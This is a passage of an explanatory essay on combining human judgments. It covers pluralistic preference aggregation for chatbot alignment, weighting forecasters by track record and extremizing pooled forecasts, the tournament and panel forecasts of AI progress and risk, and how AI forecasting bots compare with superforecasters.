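Simulations that Haghtalab and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave more encouraging results. They generated artificial users from Arena's votes on 20 models. When users with similar tasks had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five, while the new methods passed for every list length. To use the new methods, a leaderboard would have to choose each visitor's comparisons based on that visitor's earlier answers, so it could not just recalculate its ranking from old votes.

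A chatbot has to give one answer at a time, so a shortlist doesn't help it directly. If 51% of people prefer firm letters and 49% prefer apologetic ones, a chatbot trained to maximise the learned reward will write firm letters every time, unless the developer also penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, under which the chatbot would write firm letters about 51% of the time.

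With more than two options, comparisons alone don't reveal how many people put each one first. They do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is A must prefer it to every rival, so the share of such people cannot exceed A's lowest win rate against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_i$ and give each option the probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the five raters, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. The method therefore chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which matches the raters' first choices. In general, each option gets at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the limits. The method also restricts what a group can gain by lying. For example, a group that makes up 20% of the population can never get its favourite chosen more than 60% of the time.

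Giving every group a proportional share can mean choosing less popular options. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee proportional shares and also always choose the Condorcet winner, so they add a setting that moves the result towards one or the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With the most proportional setting, the chosen film beat a random one 59.9% of the time, and each film's chance of being chosen was at least 49% of its share of first choices. With ordinary RLHF, the chosen film beat a random one 77.8% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being chosen. In tests on a small language model, the trade-off was clear for artificial data about favourite colours and much weaker for ordinary requests, where another AI model supplied the preferences.

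Proportional answers also aren't matched to the people who want them. If 80% of users like firm letters and the chatbot always writes them, 80% get the kind they like. If it writes firm letters 80% of the time at random, only 68% do (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Randomness could be much worse for safety questions, since a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions one time in five is still dangerous.

Maximal lotteries rely less on chance. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option, or mixture of options, beats a random draw from it more than half the time. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the five raters get A every time. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each has a one-third chance. Adding copies of C doesn't change the chances of A or B, which removes one way weak alternatives can distort a ranking.

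But a shift in opinion from 51–49 to 49–51 still reverses the result. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues found that this matters for real leaderboards. They divided Arena votes by the language of the request, and for the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups disagreed about which model was better 42–47% of the time.

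They therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lowest win rate across all plausible mixtures of groups. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one gave that model 36% and divided most of the rest between DeepSeek R1 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served ones. In its strongest form, however, the method allows for any mixture of groups, so it protects Polish speakers however few they are. Because a group's size no longer affects its influence, the method no longer counts people equally.

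### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers who collect several ratings of each answer often reduce them to a majority verdict before training. Each rater has an equal vote, but those in the minority have no effect on what the model learns about that answer.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what counting everyone equally gives up. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to each rate five chatbot responses on gender-related subjects, scoring them from 1 to 5 on toxicity and four other qualities. The raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time, and some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

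Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and the table gives the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
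| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The difference between the two methods was more than twice the difference between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's.

Part of the advantage might come from having more data. Each response had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the models roughly three times as many examples as keeping one verdict per response. Unanimous ratings covered only about 15% of the responses, which probably explains their poor result. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, while majority voting did hardly better than using one person's opinion. This suggests the minority ratings held useful information about how toxic a response was. Representing each group fairly is a separate reason to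 preserve disagreement, and lower toxicity doesn't show that the models did so.

Even if every rating goes into the training data, a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a range of possible scores instead. The range can be wide for an answer that most people like and a few strongly dislike, and narrow for one that everybody finds acceptable. A cautious developer can choose answers by the lower end of the range instead of the middle. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the preference model was much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

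### What equal votes leave out

Equal counting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These scores are hard to interpret as a preference, but equal counting still gives this rater a full vote.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

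It isn't clear that the new verdicts were better. The measure of inconsistency was how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, adjusted for how that person used the scale, so someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting raters who look inconsistent would improve a reward model.

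Equal votes also don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 of every 100 users are in this group, and each gains one point if the chatbot leaves the information out, while each of the other 20 loses 50 points. Leaving it out wins by 80 votes to 20, although the total gain is 80 points and the total loss is 1,000.

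Matching the raters to the chatbot's users doesn't help, because most of the users prefer other content. The Borda count can partly reflect how strongly raters feel, since an option gets fewer points for being ranked last than for being ranked second, but this requires at least three options. With only two, a mild preference and a desperate need produce the same label.

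## Does weighting by track record make forecasts more accurate?

Equal votes give skilled and unskilled forecasters the same weight, but anyone who pools forecasts can score each forecaster's record and give more weight to the better forecasters. Researchers have studied for more than fifty years whether this improves the pooled forecast, and their results conflict.

### From five probabilities to one

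Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that a company other than Google will lead the chatbot leaderboard at the end of June 2027. They say 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 95%.

The simple mean is 76%. The median, the middle forecast, is 75% and would stay there if the highest forecast rose from 95% to 99%. A third method converts each forecast to log odds (0.41, 0.85, 1.10, 1.39 and 2.94), averages them to get 1.34, and converts that average back to a probability of 79%. This is higher than the simple mean because averaging log odds gives confident forecasts more influence. A 95% forecast means odds of 19 to 1, compared with only 4 to 1 for an 80% forecast.

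To use track records, the pooler multiplies each person's log odds by a weight $w_i$ and divides by the total weight:

$$\bar L = \frac{\sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the person who said 95% has the best record and gets a weight of three, while the others get one each, the pooled forecast rises to 86%.

The last step is extremizing, which pushes the pooled figure away from 50%. The usual formula turns a pooled probability $\bar p$ into

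$$\hat p = \frac{\bar p^{\,a}}{\bar p^{\,a} + (1-\bar p)^a}$$

which is the same as multiplying its log odds by $a$. With $a = 1.5$, 86% becomes 94%.

| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Simple mean | 76% |
| Median | 75% |
| Mean of log odds | 79% |
| Weighted mean of log odds | 86% |
| Weighted mean of log odds, extremized | 94% |

If another company leads, the 94% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.004 and the simple mean gets 0.058. If Google leads, the scores are 0.88 and 0.58.

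A group's forecast can reasonably be more confident than its average member's when the members have different evidence. Two independent clues that each justify a forecast of 80% together justify 94%, because their log odds add. If two forecasters have seen one clue each, their average is only 80%, and extremizing with $a = 2$ raises it to 94%. If both saw the same clue, 80% is already right and $a$ should be 1. The best value of $a$ therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

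*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves a general version of this. Suppose each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate, the frequency with which such events normally happen. The pooler should therefore move the average away from the base rate, which is not always 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the pooled forecast should be higher than 30%. Applying $a = 1.5$ around the base rate raises it to 36%, while the standard formula would lower it to 22%.

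### Learning the weights

The oldest way to set weights is by the inverse of past error. For numerical forecasts with independent errors, the best weights are proportional to one over each person's error variance (their average squared error, if they have no systematic bias). If one forecaster has a variance of 1 and another has 4, their weights should be 80% and 20%. The combined forecast has a variance of 0.80, compared with 1.25 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecaster alone. For probability forecasts, the Brier score can replace error variance.

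Past error is an imperfect guide to what a person adds to a group, since forecasters who follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask instead whether the crowd would have done worse without that person. They score the crowd's mean forecast on each past event, remove the person, and score it again. The person's contribution is the average difference:

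$$C_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N_j}\left(S_i - S_i^{-j}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the crowd's score on event $i$, $S_i^{-j}$ is its score without person $j$, and $N_j$ is the number of events that person forecast. A perfect score is 100, and always forecasting 50% earns 75. Only people with positive contributions get weight, in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose two people give an event a 90% chance and a third gives it 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd scores 46 with the dissenter and 19 without, so the dissenter's contribution is +27. If it does happen, the dissenter lowers the crowd's score by only 6 points. The dissenter would get a positive weight if more than about 18% of such events didn't happen.

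Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They used 104 events and the 420 people who had forecast at least ten of them. To predict each event, they calculated the weights from the other events.

| How the forecasts were pooled | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.5 |
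| Everyone, equal weights | 83.7 |
| Best 220 by past score, weighted by past score | 80.1 |
| Everyone, weighted by past score | 77.4 |

Weighting people by their own past scores was worse than ignoring their records. Budescu and Chen attribute this to raw scores not separating people well when nearly everyone gets the same events right or wrong. Contribution weights beat the plain mean on 71 of 90 later events. They did worse on the 16 economic events, where the average score fell from 83.7 to 78.6. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical tournament.

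### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence for using track records comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won it. In one of the project's experiments, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, beat the simple mean of stated forecasts. But according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, the most accurate method was to have people forecast in teams and combine their answers with an algorithm that gave skilled forecasters more weight. The algorithm also gave recent forecasts more weight and pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, so the method's accuracy can't be attributed to weighting by skill alone.

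Each season, the project promoted its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, to work with one another. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these small elite crowds with crowds three times as large. Its version of the Brier score sums the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Over 136 questions, 139 superforecasters in teams scored 0.156, 23% lower than the 0.203 scored by 430 other forecasters in teams. In prediction markets, the elite crowd's lead was 20%. Under a logarithmic score, its lead was 18% in teams and 14% in markets.

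The algorithm gave the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median one. Even so, a simple mean of the superforecasters' latest forecasts had a 15% lower Brier score than the larger crowd's weighted and extremized forecast.

The formula for correlated judges helps explain how a third as many people could do better. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.3, cutting a crowd from 430 to 139 raises the error variance of its average by only about 1%. The smaller crowd's average will therefore be more accurate if its members are even slightly better individually.

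Skill may not explain all of the superforecasters' lead. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season, and the project invited only superforecasters to its in-person workshops. The study also compared separate crowds, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' crowd would have done better with ordinary forecasters included at a low weight.

The evidence that amateur forecasters outperform professionals is weaker. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reported that superforecasters beat the intelligence community by about 30%. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* puts the amateurs' advantage over expert analysts at 10% in a fair comparison, a difference that was not statistically significant.

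Finding an elite also takes a lot of work. The project had thousands of people answer hundreds of questions over several years. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson, who was on another team in the tournament, accepts that selection makes sense for a manager who can do this work and who trusts whoever picks the elite. For public institutions, he would let as many people as possible take part, because he fears that the officials who certify forecasters would be pressured to favour some groups.

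### Spotting good forecasters before the results are in

A new panel has no track record, and its first questions may take months to resolve. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested five ways to score forecasters using only one another's forecasts.

One of these scores, correlated agreement, measures how much more often two people agree than chance would predict. Suppose each says yes to half the questions. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree 50% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the score is 0.30. Someone who says no to everything scores zero, even if no is usually right, because that person agrees with others only as often as chance would predict. For probabilities, the method treats a forecast of 70% as a 70% chance of saying yes.

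This works if the truth is the only reason people's answers correlate, because the people who agree most with others are then the ones who know most. But if a large group shares a mistaken belief, its members will agree with one another and look like experts.

Wang, Liu and Chen tested five peer scores on 14 sets of human forecasts, including four from the Good Judgment Project. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the people whose peer scores were in the top 10%, or of the top ten people if that was more. The average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.22 to 0.23 depending on the peer score, compared with 0.29 for the plain mean of everyone's forecasts. With each peer score, the method beat the plain mean by a statistically significant margin on at least eight datasets and lost by a statistically significant margin on one.

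The method can also fail badly. In one set of 90 questions, where a majority vote was right only 62% of the time, the selected groups scored between 0.52 and 0.54 (lower is better). That was worse than the plain mean, which scored 0.47, and worse than saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.50.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be more accurate given enough data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence, which mostly concerns statistical models. In M4, a recent forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. A 2013 comparison of methods for forecasting economic growth and unemployment found that few beat the simple average.

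Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. But whoever combines the forecasts has to estimate the variances from past results. If a lucky run by the first forecaster leads to weights of 80% and 20%, the combined variance is 0.700, which is 12% worse than with equal weights.

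In this example, estimated weights do better than equal weights on average only if the estimates are typically off by less than ten percentage points. That takes roughly two dozen past questions per forecaster, assuming forecast errors follow a bell curve. When the variances are 1 and 4, a handful of questions is enough, because equal weights are much further from the best ones. Weighting therefore helps when forecasters differ greatly in skill or have long records.

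The best weights are harder to estimate for larger groups. If forecasters' errors are correlated, the best weights depend on how each pair's errors vary together, so weighting 50 forecasters means estimating 50 variances and 1,225 covariances.

The result of one yes-or-no question is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose home teams win 60% of their games. One forecaster always gives them a 60% chance, and another always gives them 40%. After ten games, the worse forecaster still has a 17% chance of having the better Brier score and a 20% chance of tying.

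One remedy is to let past results move the weights only part of the way. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, start from prior weights $s_i$ based on past performance. In one version of their method, they then choose weights that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i^2(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 + \lambda\sum_i (w_i-s_i)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is a person's current forecast and $\bar\mu$ is the centre of the crowd. The first term takes weight away from people far from the consensus, and the second keeps everyone near their prior weight. A larger $\lambda$ makes past performance count for more, which protects a good forecaster who has an unusual view. The method beat the alternatives they tried on Walmart sales and on economic indicators. Their theorem is more modest: as the number of forecasters grows, the error shrinks at the same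 rate as that of a simple mean.

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) found no clear advantage for performance weights, possibly because the track records were short. The study pooled forecasts of US COVID-19 cases and deaths from people and computer models in six monthly rounds in 2021, with only 12 targets. Under one method of filling in missing forecasts, performance weights and equal weights did about equally well for cases. For deaths, performance weights did better than equal weights for computer models and worse for people. Another method reversed both results for deaths. The average human forecaster had missed 71% of the forecasts by the cut-off date. McAndrew and colleagues concluded that the choice of weights was "still unclear", which seems right because the results depended on how they filled in the missing forecasts.

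Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has published two pooled forecasts for the same questions. Its Community Prediction was a median that favoured recent forecasts but ignored track records. The Metaculus Prediction gave better forecasters more weight and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It was only slightly more accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

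### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, offer a way to make sense of these results. They imagine a hidden quantity $Z^*$ that adds up everything pushing an event towards or away from happening. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, $Z_k$, which can differ from $Z^*$ in three ways:

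$$\text{bias} = E[Z_k]-E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information} = \operatorname{Cov}(Z_k, Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise} = \operatorname{Var}(Z_k)-\operatorname{Cov}(Z_k, Z^*)$$

Bias is a systematic error, such as always overestimating the chance of change. Information is the part of the variation in a person's forecasts that correlates with actual outcomes, and noise is the rest.

Satopää and colleagues applied this model to the Good Judgment Project's data. For untrained people working alone, averaging improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by cancelling noise. It lost about 0.02 of that gain because it also pulls probabilities towards 50% and dilutes knowledge that only one person has.

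They also analyzed the components of the project's more elaborate kind of algorithm, which used only recent forecasts, weighted people by accuracy and how often they updated, and recalibrated the pooled forecast to fit past outcomes, including by extremizing it. Recalibration alone did about as well as all three together. In the full version, weighting and recency helped mainly by reducing noise, while recalibration accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information.

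If everyone's forecasts are too cautious, no set of weights can fix the problem, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The peer-prediction tests fit this explanation. On the four Good Judgment Project datasets, the plain mean had an average Brier score of 0.16, and selecting people by the best-performing peer score reduced the score to about 0.08. Giving everyone equal weight, averaging their log odds and extremizing with $a = 2$ also gave about 0.08.

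Extremizing tended to make the pooled forecast worse in the sets where most people were often wrong. Satopää and colleagues also found that recalibration could add noise to long-range forecasts by treating chance patterns in past data as real.

Track-record weights should help most when some people's forecasts are reliably less noisy or better informed than others'. These information gaps are more likely shortly before an event, when attentive people have seen news that others have missed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that everyone is about equally ignorant far in advance, and that correcting a shared bias then helps more than weighting.

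Equal weights work well for people who already share what they know and differ mainly by random error. This describes the superforecasters, who discussed questions in teams. Averaging their forecasts worked as well as methods that used their past results, except shortly before events. The Metaculus result may have a similar explanation, since the Community Prediction already favoured recent forecasts, which left less room for the weights to improve it.

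### Selecting people or fine-tuning their weights

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes two uses for a measure of skill: setting weights and choosing a smaller crowd. Choosing a crowd requires a less precise measure, because the pooler only has to decide whether each person is above or below a cutoff. A noisy record will usually put very good and very bad forecasters on the correct side. Mistakes are most common among people near the cutoff, and swapping one of them for another has little effect on the pooled forecast.

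In Budescu and Chen's study, dropping everyone with a negative contribution and weighting the rest equally produced about 60% of the total gain over the plain mean. Giving the remaining people unequal weights produced the other 40%.

In a second study, using professional forecasts of European inflation, Budescu and Chen found that equal weights did better than contribution weights once they had cut the group to fewer than 16 people. A simple average of the top six scored best, at 62.6, compared with 61.6 for the same six weighted by contribution and 57.9 for an equally weighted average of everyone. Groups of fewer than three did worse than the full crowd. Wang, Liu and Chen likewise found that graded weights, even after tuning, performed about the same as a simple average of the top forecasters.

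Selecting forecasters by track record doesn't always improve accuracy. On Metaculus, groups of the five to thirty people with the best reputation scores almost always did worse than the whole community. Those scores partly reflected how much people took part, and a small group of volunteers may not update its forecasts when the news changes. Superforecasters, by contrast, had teammates and were encouraged to keep updating.

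A track record may also fail to carry over to a new subject. Among the professionals who forecast both European inflation and economic growth, 41% made a positive contribution on one but not the other. On growth, neither contribution weights nor equal weights beat a forecast that gave every range of outcomes the same probability, so the forecasters showed little skill on that subject.

The group also has to be large enough for its members' errors to cancel out. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, an average of six people has an error variance 38% higher than an average of 430 equally skilled people, while an average of twenty is only 11% higher. Budescu and Chen identified six as the best size from results they already had. Wang, Liu and Chen found little difference between keeping the top 5% and the top 20%, as long as they kept at least ten people, so someone starting a new panel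 has little reason to cut it to six.

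## Whose forecasts about AI have earned more weight?

Skill at forecasting elections, wars and inflation may not carry over to AI, so it matters who has done well on AI questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Its 172 questions covered dates from 2024 to 2100. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts while discussing them in teams, and each team wrote up its members' arguments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

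Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

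Extinction here includes any fall in the population below 5,000, so participants with low estimates argued that an AI would have to hunt down people in deserts, jungles and remote islands, and would have little reason to do so. Those with high estimates replied that it might invent technologies nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of taking resources that people need.

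The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some commenters on the announcement blamed the format. One remembered teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Giving the experts more weight therefore also gives more weight to one community, and to those of its members willing to debate extinction for four months.

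### One tournament, four headlines

Anyone who wants a single figure for AI-caused extinction by 2100 has to decide how much each group should count. These are the results of pooling the two medians, 0.38% and 3%:

| Weights and method | Pooled chance |
|---|---|
| Three to one for superforecasters, log odds | 0.6% |
| Equal weights, log odds | 1.1% |
| Equal weights, plain average | 1.7% |
| Three to one for experts, log odds | 1.8% |

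A headline writer could honestly report odds of about one in 160 or one in 55, depending on how the two groups' forecasts are combined. Counting each person equally is also a choice of weights. Since 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered, it gives the superforecasters about three times the experts' total weight. If the two groups are weighted equally, switching from log odds to a plain average raises the figure almost as much as tripling the experts' weight does.

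Extremizing makes an even larger difference. Multiplying the log odds of the 1.1% figure by 1.5 lowers it to about 0.11%. Extremizing improved forecasts about geopolitics, but it should push a forecast away from the base rate, and nobody has a base rate for extinction by AI.

The wording of the question may matter more than any of these choices. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The survey didn't test the tournament's participants. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view.

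### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing between the groups would have.

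The AI questions look different. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

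Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. We can estimate how much extra weight this earns the experts by treating each group as one forecaster and comparing the probabilities they gave to the actual results. On MATH, the experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour. That overstates the evidence, because language models generally improved faster than expected and the four results are therefore not independent. If they amount to a single observation, the ratio is closer to three to one.

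Another reason for caution is that experts may simply expect technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right about AI and wrong about green energy. On the climate questions, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon capture from the air would grow, and experts did so by more.

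Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, so no weighting of their forecasts could have given the actual result more than a 21.4% chance. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse, lowering even the experts' figure to about 12%.

Individual track records have helped somewhat on AI questions. In Metaculus's early analysis of its own results, the plain community median had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The version that weighted people by past performance and extremized the result scored 0.182, a bigger gain than the site saw across all subjects in 2021. But on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, the weighted version did slightly worse, with an error score of 0.103 against 0.096. On the worst of those questions, the community had been overconfident, and extremizing made the forecasts more so.

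### A monthly panel

The institute now runs a larger and more frequent test called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). LEAP is a monthly survey of 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, together with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three surveys, and where they didn't, experts tended to expect more progress.

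One question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. The survey closed on 15 September 2025, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came fourteen months later.

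A forecast of 60% for something that happened earns a Brier score of 0.16, which isn't bad, but the forecast looks worse on timing. If the chance had been the same every month until the end of 2040, a 60% forecast would imply only about a 7% chance of a solution in the first fourteen months, and even an 81% forecast would imply just 12%. Leading human and AI forecasters hadn't caught up by the summer of 2026, when they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

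LEAP's forecasts of AI test scores went out of date even faster. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, panelists forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

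By then the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the same people's answers nine months apart. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will change society by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, which cut the gap between them by about half. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's date. In the tenth survey, from June and July 2026, both groups' median answer was that US chatbot users would need to be paid about $450 a month to give up AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

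Giving experts more weight to correct for excessive caution, as the 2022 results might suggest, would now move the forecast on the eight-hour question in the wrong direction. Individual track records should go out of date less easily than labels such as "expert". The institute plans to find out which panelists did best on questions like the programming question and what they believe about other subjects.

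### AI systems as forecasters

Some of the most accurate forecasters are now AI systems. ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, scores them against superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from forecasting and betting sites and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of equal accuracy between it and the superforecasters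 gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed could easily arise by chance. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, which explains the "likely" in the title.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to such comparisons several months earlier in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so AI systems answer different questions and the scores need a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Access to data also helps more than judgment on many of the questions. And with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by luck. If twenty equally good systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

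Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable. The institute itself warns that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also argued that superforecasters had a large lead on market questions, but that argument no longer holds after Cassi's result.

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the 2026 comparison.

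Someone pooling forecasts on ordinary questions therefore has good reason to give the best AI systems about as much weight as the best people. AI progress is an exception. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, so adding AI systems to a human panel probably wouldn't correct the panel's main error.

### One vote per bot?

AI systems are easy to copy, which makes equal votes a strange rule for a panel that includes them. If 100 bots join ten people and each has one vote, the bots get 91% of the votes. Many of the bots may run on the same few commercial models and draw on the same news, so they would make many of the same mistakes.

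If the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.6, then by the earlier formula for correlated judges, ten bots are equivalent to 1.56 independent forecasters and 274 bots to 1.66. The extra 264 bots therefore add almost no new information, and they can lower the average quality a great deal. In Wilson's results, the team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below.

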